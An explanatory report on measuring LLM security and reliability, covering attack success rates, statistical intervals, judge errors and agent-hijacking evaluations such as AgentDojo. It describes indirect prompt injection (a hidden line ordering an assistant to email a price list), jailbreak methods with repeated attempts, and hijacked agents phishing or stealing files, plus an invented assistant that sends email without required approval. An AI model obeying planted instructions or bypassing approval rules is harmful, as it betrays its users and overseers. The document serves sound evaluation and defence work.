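# Choosing security and reliability metrics for LLM systems

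## What a metric measures and what makes it worth keeping

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Organisations usually give the model written instructions, connect it to documents and to tools such as email, add filters, and make the resulting LLM system available to users. The people who run the system can count hundreds of things about it, such as blocked requests, test scores, complaints and the results of staged attacks, but they can act on only a few. Security and reliability metrics are the few numbers they track against a target to decide whether to release the system, restrict it, repair it or leave it alone.

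Security and reliability metrics can track prompt injection, data leakage, confabulation and departure from intended behaviour. An invented example shows how these failures differ.

### One assistant, four failures

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions from internal documents and can send email.

A buyer asks an AI assistant to summarise a supplier's offer. The supplier's file contains a line of white type on a white page, with orders for any AI system to email the company's price list to an outside address, and the assistant sends the list. This is prompt injection, in which a system obeys an attacker's text as if it were an instruction. The generative AI edition of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds. An attacker types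 a direct injection into the system and plants an indirect one, like the line in the supplier's file, in data that the system is likely to retrieve.

Data can leak without an attacker. Suppose a sales trainee asks an assistant what regional managers earn. The assistant can search the whole document store, including a personnel folder the trainee can't open, and it replies with a named manager's salary.

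Another employee asks how much parental leave he can take. The handbook gives sixteen weeks, but the assistant answers twenty, with no sign of doubt, and cites a section that doesn't exist. NIST calls this confabulation, the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. Its fuller description also includes output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts what the system produced earlier in the conversation. By that definition, an assistant that answers sixteen weeks and then twenty has confabulated, and a reviewer can tell without checking the handbook. The more familiar terms are "hallucination" and "fabrication". NIST notes that some commenters object to both because they treat the system as if it were human, which is itself one of the risks NIST lists. Confabulation occurs because the model generates statistically likely text, which is often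 true but sometimes false, and the tone is the same in both cases.

The fourth failure is the hardest to notice. The company's rules require the assistant to show a draft and wait for approval before it sends any email outside the company. A team leader asks it to chase a late invoice, and it sends the reminder at once. This breaks the rule, even though the message is accurate, reaches the right person and discloses nothing confidential.

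One event can count as several types of failure. The email with the price list was an injection, a leak and a breach of the approval rule, so a company that added up its totals for the four types would count it three times.

### Assessments, measures and metrics

*Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) distinguishes between assessment, measurement and metrics, which people often use interchangeably. The guide is volume 1 of NIST Special Publication 800-55 and covers information security in general, not AI in particular. An assessment is any act of judging something against defined criteria. Measurement is assessment that produces quantities, and a measure is the objective, quantifiable value that results. Metrics are measures and assessment results that an organisation designs to track progress, support decisions and improve performance against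 a set target.

A metric is a measure that someone tracks against a target to make a decision. NIST's definition is broader and would also let a colour rating serve as a metric, but the narrower sense is more useful for LLM systems. For example, if a company's security officer reads an assistant's logs and rates the danger of leakage "medium", that is an assessment, not a measure. The same is true of a rating of 3 on a five-point scale, because the 3 means nothing outside the scale. If 6 of 300 test requests return a document that the requester may not open, the result is a measure, because 2% means the same thing to everyone. It becomes a metric once the company sets a limit of 1%, repeats the test every month and agrees to disconnect the personnel folder whenever the result exceeds the limit.

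Schroeder and colleagues sort measures into four types.

| Type | What it shows | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | How far a control is in place | Share of document folders whose access rules the assistant enforces |
| Effectiveness | How well the control works | Share of test requests that bring back a closed document |
| Efficiency | How quickly the control gives useful feedback and people deal with the problem | Hours between a leak and its discovery |
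| Impact | What security means for the organisation's mission | Yearly cost of dealing with leaks |

In this scheme, efficiency means speed, and cost counts as impact. Organisations start with implementation measures and never fully retire them, because they record what exists. They are also the easiest to mistake for measures of safety. The company could enforce access rules on every folder and still leak salaries because somebody once pasted salary figures into a presentation that all staff can open. Only an effectiveness measure would reveal that leak, and the rates of the four failures are all effectiveness measures.

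The guide's most practical advice is to drop any metric that neither directly illustrates the performance of a valid control nor tracks a material risk to the organisation's objective. Newcomers tend to adopt whatever data they already have and hope to narrow it down later, but Schroeder and colleagues say that with quantitative metrics, at least at first, "less is often more". One of their examples is a company that cares above all about keeping its public website available. The average number of port scans (automated probes for open connections) per day might be accurate but would have no bearing on that goal.

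This guide has two limits when applied to LLM systems. It places privacy outside its scope, although it notes that many of the principles may carry over, and leakage is often a privacy matter. It also contains nothing on how to test a language model. NIST has begun to fill that gap with drafts. In January 2026 it called for comments on one of them in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which concedes that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) set out a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives. Comments on it closed on 6 October.

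### Three tests for a measure

Three tests combine the guide's advice with the needs of non-specialists. A metric is **meaningful** if it tracks a harm and can change a decision, **measurable** if the organisation can afford to repeat the measurement, and **communicable** if a non-specialist draws the right conclusion from it.

The number of prompts that the assistant's filter blocked last month fails the first test. It rises when attackers try harder, when the filter improves and when the filter starts to reject honest requests, and each of these needs a different response. Two weeks of attacks by hired specialists would be very informative but would fail the second test, because few companies could afford to repeat them every time the supplier updates the model. An attack success rate is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved. A rate of 4% may pass the first two tests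 and fail the third, because a director could easily take it to mean that 4% of the assistant's emails are dangerous, when it means that 4% of deliberate attacks in a test succeeded.

The first half of the meaningful test is whether a metric tracks a harm. Researchers call this construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure, and it is often in doubt. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard test sets for language models. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Just over half of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A company that picks a published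 safety score for its assistant therefore cannot assume that the score measures safety.

Schroeder and colleagues list seven characteristics of a sound measure. Most of them fall under one of the three tests.

| Characteristic | What it requires | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Data that reflect the stated security objectives | Meaningful |
| Correctness | Collection that follows a set specification | Measurable |
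| Consistency | A result that does not depend on who measures | Measurable |
| Replicability | The same result on repetition under identical conditions | Measurable |
| Numeric precision | Objective data in real numbers | Measurable, in part |
| Time-based reference | A fixed point in time for collection and analysis | Communicable, in part |
| Unit-based standardisation | Standard units and formats | Communicable |

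The seven criteria are an imperfect fit in several ways. None requires that a measure be able to change a decision; the guide puts that idea in its definition of a metric and its advice on what to drop. The criteria also omit cost, although the authors write elsewhere that meaningful measures are "obtainable, repeatable, and feasible". Numeric precision can work against communication. A leakage rate of 2.13% from 300 attempts looks more certain than it is, and no whole number of leaks in 300 gives that rate. A date helps readers follow a trend, but for the assistant it is also needed to repeat the test. A supplier may replace the model behind the same product name, so the record should include the model version next to the date.

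Replicability is the criterion that fits LLM systems worst. An LLM system can give different answers to the same prompt, so the result to replicate is a rate over many trials. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled fixed prompts 100 times per configuration. Safety failures still appeared in about 5.5% of cases at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the output. The estimated failure rate was close to zero with few samples per prompt and settled at a higher level only after a moderate number of repeats.

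### A rate is an estimate

Suppose the company feeds the assistant 300 poisoned documents, and in 12 cases the assistant sends the email the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is 12/300, or 4%. This figure depends on several choices that another tester could have made differently.

The numerator depends on what counts as a success, which might or might not include a draft that the assistant wrote but never sent. The denominator depends on what counts as an attempt. If the assistant could not open 60 of the 300 documents, excluding them raises the success rate from 4% (12 of 300) to 5% (12 of 240). The sample is the 300 documents tested, out of all those an attacker might have written. The judge is the person or program that decides whether each attempt succeeded, here a simple rule that checks the log for an email to the attacker's address. Judges that have to interpret text make mistakes,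 which distort comparisons between rates.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how a published figure can go wrong at this level. Red-teaming means attacking a system to test it, and Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, the developer's report on the model, described 328 test prompts, four of which drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. That supports a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were bad. The rate that matters to users is the rate per response, which cannot be calculated from the card. In a preliminary review of nine such documents, Kaur found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate.

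The interval shows how far chance in sampling could have moved the result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions and estimates the average over that population. For a yes-or-no outcome with observed rate p in n trials, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below p to 1.96 above. For 12 successes in 300, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points and the interval is about 1.8% to 6.2%. The 95% means that if the company repeatedly drew fresh samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate.

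Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Leaving these out changes conclusions. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which is often untrue of test sets. Results tend to be correlated across questions about the same passage, and across rewordings of the same attack. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller obtained a standard error of 0.44 points when he ignored the grouping and 1.34 when he allowed for it. Repeated answers to the same question aren't independent either. Asking 30 questions ten times each makes the score for each question somewhat more precise, but the sample from the wider population is still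 only 30 questions, so the evaluator should average the ten answers to each question before computing the standard error.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the company adds a filter, runs 300 new attacks and none succeeds. The observed rate is zero, so the formula above gives a standard error of zero and an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, take this as the clearest sign that the usual method, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), fails on small tests. In their simulations, the true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and with 100 questions the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

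A better answer estimates how high the true rate could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of seeing no successful attacks. If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit of the interval is the p at which this probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

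By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/300, or 1%. A system that fails on 1% of attacks would still pass all 300 trials about 4.9% of the time. If 500 poisoned documents reach the assistant in a year, a true rate of 1% means about five successful attacks.

Statisticians have several more exact formulas and disagree about which to prefer. Kaur recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide in practice and favour the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For no failures in 300 trials, the upper limit is between 0.9% and 1.3%, depending on the formula and on whether the 5% error is all on one side or split between both. The difference would change hardly any decision about the assistant.

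The number of trials matters far more. By Kaur's calculation, 299 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% at this standard, while ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would get through AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure 59% of the time. A clean run of 520 still supports an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, which is useful for common failures but nearly useless for very rare ones.

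All of this again requires independent trials. If the 300 attacks are really 30 templates with ten variants each, they carry less information than 300 independent attacks would. A standard correction divides the count by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300 attacks are then equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the rule of three allows a true rate of up to 1.9%. Kaur treats this as a first approximation and prefers to model the grouping itself. The correction is larger for a human attacker, because a tester who spends an afternoon adjusting each attempt based on the last reply has run only one trial, however many prompts it took.

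A weak test can also produce a zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool clinical studies, gives the rule of three but warns readers to ask how thorough the search for harm was. Likewise, Schroeder and colleagues note that a badly designed staged phishing email may produce a better score but reveal less about whether staff would spot a well-designed one. Kaur's remedy is a positive control, a run of the same procedure on a model known to have the weakness. For the assistant, the company could repeat the 300 attacks with the new filter switched off. If the attacks still fail, the original result is no evidence that the filter works.

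An honest report to the company's directors might therefore read: "None of 300 test attacks succeeded in October. The true rate could still be about 1%." The shorter version, "Attack success rate: 0.0%", fails the communicable test.

### The fixed test and the questions behind it

Even a carefully calculated interval does not show which rate it estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

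Benchmark accuracy is the right thing to estimate when the company cares only about the questions in the test, such as forty questions on facts about leave and dismissal that its lawyers say the assistant must never get wrong. If the company writes 200 questions to learn how often staff receive false answers about the handbook, the right measure is generalized accuracy, because staff won't ask exactly those 200.

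The second estimate is less certain because a different 200 questions would have given a different score. NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the work, illustrates this with results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The intervals are wider for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed test but not on the wider set of questions.

Repeating questions makes an estimate more precise, but only up to a limit. Miller gives an example in which each answer is right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly across questions from 0% to 100%. Asking each question twice removes a third of the variance in the estimate, asking four times removes half, and further repetition can never remove more than two thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions reduces it. The company would learn more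 about its handbook answers from 400 questions asked once than from 200 asked twice.

Prompts similar to those in the test are also a narrower group than the prompts users will send. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a similarity score based on shared vocabulary, the test prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. If test prompts and real traffic differ this much, finding no failures in the test sets no upper limit on failures in real use unless the tester can give a reason to link the two. The comparison covers only ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can yet say how closely the test prompts resemble them.

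For confabulation, the company can get around this fairly easily by drawing its test questions at random from those staff have already asked the assistant. Injection is harder because the logs may contain few real attacks or none, so the company has to specify in advance the kind of attacker it has in mind and how many tries that attacker gets.

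## When two attack success rates can be compared

One supplier may report an attack success rate of 4% for its assistant, and another may report 9%. Whether the first assistant is safer depends on how each supplier arrived at its figure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make such a comparison sound. Conceptual coherence means that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately estimates its quantity.

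The paper, written mostly by researchers at Microsoft Research, explains coherence with a medical trial. If doctors compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, the comparison would be unfair however many patients they studied. Confidence intervals wouldn't help, because they account only for sampling error.

The evidence comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Most of it concerns Llama 2, a model from 2023, so we can infer little about current systems from the rates. The measurement faults are still relevant, and several also occur in tests of prompt injection.

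### From a concern to a percentage

Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack success rate in terms of four levels. The first is a loose concept, such as safety. The second is a threat model, which makes the concept precise by specifying what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what counts as success. The third is a test protocol, which applies the threat model using a set of prompts, an attack method and a judge. The fourth is the rate observed when the protocol is run. The levels might look like this for the company assistant that leaked a price list.

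| Level | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Concept | Outsiders should not be able to steer the assistant |
| Threat model | An attacker who can place one document in the supplier folder wants confidential data; success means that the data reach an outside address |
| Test protocol | 300 poisoned documents, one run each, and a rule that checks the email log |
| Observed rate | 12 of 300, or 4% |

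The threat model also specifies which attack goals are in scope and how often each occurs. The true attack success rate is the probability that an attacker achieves a goal drawn from this distribution, and the observed 4% is an estimate of it.

Errors introduced between the threat model and the observed rate are measurement errors. Better prompts or a better judge can reduce them, but can't fix a poor threat model. In the paper's example, a tester who defines an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" could measure the rate of such responses perfectly and still learn nothing about safety.

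### One attempt or 392

An attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. In a jailbreak test, each goal is a harmful request. The tester may try it once or hundreds of times, and often counts the goal as achieved if any attempt works. Extra attempts therefore raise the rate even if the attack and the system stay the same.

Chouldechova and colleagues identified a clear case of two success rates that can't be compared. In a 2023 study, Huang and colleagues reported a rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreak method and 0.31 for a leading rival on the same model, and concluded that their method was more effective. For their own method, they sampled 392 responses per goal, and the judge ruled on the one that a scoring model picked as most promising. For the rival, they used a single response per goal. Their method may be more effective, but comparing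 these two rates can't establish that.

The calculation behind the rule of three also shows how much the number of attempts matters. If each attempt at a goal has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the probability that at least one of K = 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K, or about 0.98. The same method would therefore score 1% with one attempt per goal and 98% with 392.

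The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. An attacker who learns from each refusal will usually succeed more often than the formula predicts. If some hidden factor makes all the attempts at a goal succeed or fail together, the formula overestimates the attack success rate.

The formula also applies to one goal at a time, and goals differ in difficulty, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each goal its own success probability. Putting an average p into the formula always overstates the success rate when goals differ. Suppose half the goals have p = 0.02 and the other half can't be achieved at all. The average is still 0.01, for which the formula gives 98% after 392 attempts. The actual rate is 50%, because the attacker has achieved almost all of the first half and none of the second.

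This explains what Chouldechova and colleagues saw when they reran the experiment on Llama 2. They took 49 responses per prompt at each of 49 settings, some of which made the model's answers more random than others. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting, but the rate for the best of 49 rose as the answers became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts and raised it from zero to slightly above zero for others. These changes left the average almost the same but let an attacker who kept trying achieve more goals.

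The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack looks best. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on 50 goals. The first scored 64% with up to 25 responses per goal, and the second scored 32% with one. When both were allowed up to five, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The change also altered how the first method searched, and the researchers did not repeat the runs, so the result doesn't establish which method is better.

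An attack success rate over many attempts may still be the right metric for a patient attacker with unlimited tries. If a service locks an account after three refusals, evaluators should measure the success rate over three attempts instead. They should choose the number of attempts based on the threat model before running the test.

### The same request, asked 50 times

A jailbreak method that gets 50 attempts per goal should at least outperform sending the unaltered request 50 times. Many studies use a weaker baseline. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each roughly 50 attempts per goal, but their baseline was a single response to each unaltered request.

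Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests from that study, unaltered, to Llama 2 a total of 50 times, using a setting that made its answers vary widely. Their judge flagged at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best method had scored 88% on this model, give or take 4 percentage points, and most of the others had scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that the 83% and 88% are not directly comparable because the two studies used different judges, though they expect the judges to mostly agree.

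Some of the 0.83 is probably judge error. Nguyen and colleagues later sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2, 100 times each, and applied several judges. A classifier from the study by Huang and colleagues, which also supplied the judge behind the 0.83, counted 80% of the goals as achieved. The figure was 50% with a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, and about 42% in an informal check by hand. Even 42% is far above the result for single requests, where neither judge counted any success on this model, so the case for a baseline with equal attempts still stands.

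### Harmful requests that break no rule

Another problem is that many of the 160 requests may have been harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote ten for each of 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies prohibit. When they sent the requests unaltered, between 31% and 52% succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories 80% to 94% did. The other possible explanation for these rates is that the models were remarkably unsafe.

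Chouldechova and colleagues inspected the requests and found that answering many of them would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. One request in the adult content category was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" They published a detailed count for only one category, political activities. They judged its ten requests against the OpenAI policy likely to have been in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly lead to a violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model could do something forbidden, such as write campaign material, so a model could answer yes without writing any.

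Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks succeeded most often in this category on two OpenAI models, at over 80%, despite the company's ban. That conclusion has little support, because at most eight in ten of the requests could lead to a violation.

More generally, comparisons between categories are weak because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. A higher attack success rate for political activities than for crime may only mean that the political requests were milder. The comparison would be meaningful if the testers drew both sets from what users actually ask.

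### How a judge's errors change the rate

Even with good prompts and equal attempts, the judge can distort a comparison. Let a be the true rate, the share of responses that really are successes. The judge catches a share TPR of these (the true positive rate). Of the remaining responses, a share 1 − a of the total, it wrongly flags a share FPR (the false positive rate). Adding the two groups gives the rate that the judge will report on average:

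expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two hypothetical systems that both have a true rate of 0.5.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes flagged | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Non-successes flagged | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Expected rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System A looks safer by 14 percentage points, although the two systems are equally vulnerable. The gap appears because the judge misses more successful attacks on A and counts more failed attacks as successes on B. Comparing the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this, because it is 80% on both systems.

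Published results suggest that the choice of judge can change which model has the higher attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave Haiku 64% and Sonnet 36%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges against 6,642 human labels. The judges' accuracy varied with the attack and the target model, and was often close to chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate fell to last place after a correction for false alarms. But people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the near-chance accuracy applies only to the harder cases a judge would see.

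Some differences between judges come from what they count as success. Nguyen and colleagues found that one family of attacks scored 96.0% when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when the answer had to be specific and convincing. Switching to the second rule moved it from first of eight to last. In 31 of 50 responses they reviewed from one model, the model had put the request back into English without answering it.

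The more attempts a tester makes per goal, the more likely the judge is to wrongly count that goal as a success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and there are 50 attempts per goal. The K-attempt formula, with the false positive rate in place of p, gives an attack success rate of 39.5% even if every attempt failed. A tester who reports the best of 50 therefore has to check the judge on the best of 50, because checking it on single responses will make it look far more reliable than it is.

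### Correcting for the judge

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can run backwards. Writing r for the observed rate and rearranging gives

a = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. For system B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, so the apparent difference between the two systems disappears.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works only if TPR exceeds FPR (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026); otherwise the judge does no better than guessing. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

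The correction makes the result less precise. Suppose the judge flags 600 of system B's 1,000 responses, and the calibration set contains 100 real successes and 100 non-successes. The uncorrected interval runs from about 57% to 63% and misses the true rate of 50%. The corrected interval, computed by the method of Lee and colleagues, runs from roughly 40% to 60%, which includes the true rate but is more than three times as wide.

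A tester may want to save on labelling by measuring the judge's error rates on one system and reusing them for another. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is really a success. That condition fails in the example above, where applying system A's error rates to system B would give (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.73.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case with real data. Two models answered biology questions, and the first was correct more often by 4.8 percentage points. The judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.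 The correction divides by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which was only about 0.09 for the first model, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each system, along with the difference between TPR and FPR. If that difference varies between systems, that is a reason not to use the same correction for them. A matching difference is little evidence that a shared correction will work, because systems A and B both have a difference of 0.6 and sharing a correction still fails.

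### The same faults in prompt-injection tests

Evaluators can often score a prompt-injection test from a log of the system's actions, without a judge that interprets text. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) counts an attack on a web-browsing agent as successful only if the agent carries out the harmful action, such as completing a purchase. Mentioning or summarising the attacker's text doesn't count.

A loose rule for counting successful attacks can greatly inflate the success rate. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) rescored 258 recorded attack runs under two rules. The success rate was 21.7% when any use of the tool the attacker wanted counted as a success, but 1.2% when the rule also checked what the agent did with the tool. The difference came from agents that used the same tool for the user's legitimate task. In the company's case, the loose rule would count an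 ordinary email to a customer as a successful attack whenever a poisoned document was present.

These figures fit the judge-error formula. They imply that 3 of the 258 runs were real successes (1.2%) and that the judge wrongly counted 53 of the other 255 as successes, a false positive rate of about 21%. Because real successes were so rare, nearly all the reported ones were false alarms.

Shaw also found that 39 of the 43 attack texts in the benchmark had never reached the agent, but the benchmark counted each one as a trial. After both repairs, one model's rate fell from 62.8% to zero successes in 43 attacks. The model had opened the poisoned material in 41 of them, so those attacks had a chance to work. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, and the attacks were not adapted to the system. Shaw worked alone and doesn't name the benchmark, so it isn't clear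 how common these faults are. At least one of them also occurs in Agent Security Bench, a public test set. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that this test set counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless.

An attack success rate also depends on whether the total includes attacks that never reached the model. *MetaPI* (2026) reports one rate that includes every attack and another that excludes those that testers confirmed never reached the place where the system would read them. The company's 4%, which includes the 60 documents that the assistant could not open, corresponds to the first rate, and its 5%, which excludes them, corresponds to the second. The first rate measures how the whole system performs, including any luck or design that keeps poisoned text away from the model. The second measures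 how often attacks succeed once the model reads the text. Either is useful, but a company should not compare one supplier's first rate with another's second.

The K-attempt formula also applies when an attacker sends poisoned documents instead of prompts. If each document has a 1% chance of working and the attacker sends 20, the chance that at least one works is about 18%, provided the outcomes are independent. But 20 copies of the same document may well succeed or fail together.

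### Comparisons that remain possible

The safest comparison is between one system before and after a change, with the rest of the test protocol unchanged. The company could run the same 300 documents with the old filter and the new one, using the same number of attempts, model version, settings and judge. As a strict example, *MetaPI* stores each result under a key that changes with the attack, the defence, the instructions, the step limit or any model that affects the outcome.

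A comparison can mislead even when the protocol is frozen. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer who includes the test questions in the next version's training data, so the score improves but the test no longer measures what it did before. A filter that engineers tuned on the company's 300 documents would have the same advantage, so some documents should stay hidden from the engineers. The judge's error rates can also shift if the new version words its answers differently, so people should label a sample of responses from both versions.

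Two attack success rates can be comparable even if the test procedures differ. For example, a system that serves English and French speakers needs different test prompts in each language, but the two rates are comparable if both tests use the same definition of harm and measure it well.

Comparisons between suppliers are harder. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) concludes that nobody can rank two published injection defences without running both again, because the published figures use different benchmarks and metrics. A buyer who can test both products should give them the same goals and the same number of attempts, and check the judge on each. If the buyer has only the suppliers' reports, the 4% and 9% figures are not enough to choose between the products.

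*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, an earlier workshop paper by Chouldechova et al. (2024), said that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The 2026 version allows comparisons that meet its two conditions, and Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* now teaches those conditions.

Later proposals mostly call for more detailed reporting. Nguyen and colleagues want testers to publish success rates for several numbers of attempts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that testers should report the gap between an attack's best and average results across settings. It also proposes counting every prompt that succeeds under at least one setting. That count grows with the number of settings tried, so comparing it requires the same care as comparing success rates over many attempts.

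Red-teaming can also be useful without producing a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers often want to show that a failure is possible or to discover failures that nobody had thought of. If a tester gets the assistant to email the price list to an outsider once, the company knows it has something to repair, however many attempts it took.

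## Prompt-injection tests of AI agents in official and company reports

An agent is an LLM system that uses tools to carry out tasks, as the company assistant does when it sends an email. Agents are the main targets of indirect prompt injection because they read material from outsiders and can act on it. Government testers and AI companies publish attack success rates for agents, but their tests differ in the setting, the source of the attacks and the number of attempts.

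### The 2025 agent-hijacking evaluation

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published the results of attacks on an agent that ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released three months earlier by Anthropic. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its account of the test now appears under that name as *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect injection that leads an agent into harmful actions. The model is long out of date, but the test still clearly shows how much a success rate depends on the attacks used.

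The testers used AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messages and banking) and gives the agent tools in each. In every scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across data containing an attack meant to make it carry out a second, malicious one. The attack succeeds only if the agent completes the malicious task. The testers fixed bugs in the published scenarios and added three kinds of harm: running a program from an untrusted address, stealing a user's files in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails. Attacks of all three kinds frequently succeeded. NIST has published the extended code as *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

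AgentDojo had ranked this model among the most resistant, and the strongest existing attack succeeded only 11% of the time. Testers from the US institute and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, then developed new attacks for this model on a random selection of the workspace tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker wouldn't need detailed knowledge of the agent's environment. The model was the same throughout, so the 11% measured its resistance to existing attacks and was a poor guide to its resistance to a determined attacker.

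CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The others were to run a malicious script, to send a stranger a two-factor login code, to phish everyone the user was meeting that day, and to steal and delete the user's five largest files and demand a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often and others far less. The average does not show that the malicious script was dangerous and had a high success rate, or that file theft had a low success rate but would do great damage.

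When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose from 57% to 80%, and the rates for individual tasks changed significantly too.

### What current system cards report

AI companies publish most of their results in system cards, which describe how a developer tested a model it releases. The cards cover coding agents, which work on program files; browser agents, which read and use web pages; computer-use agents, which operate a screen much as a person would; and tool-use agents, which call services such as email. Testers may attack the model alone or with safeguards, the filters and monitors that the company puts around it.

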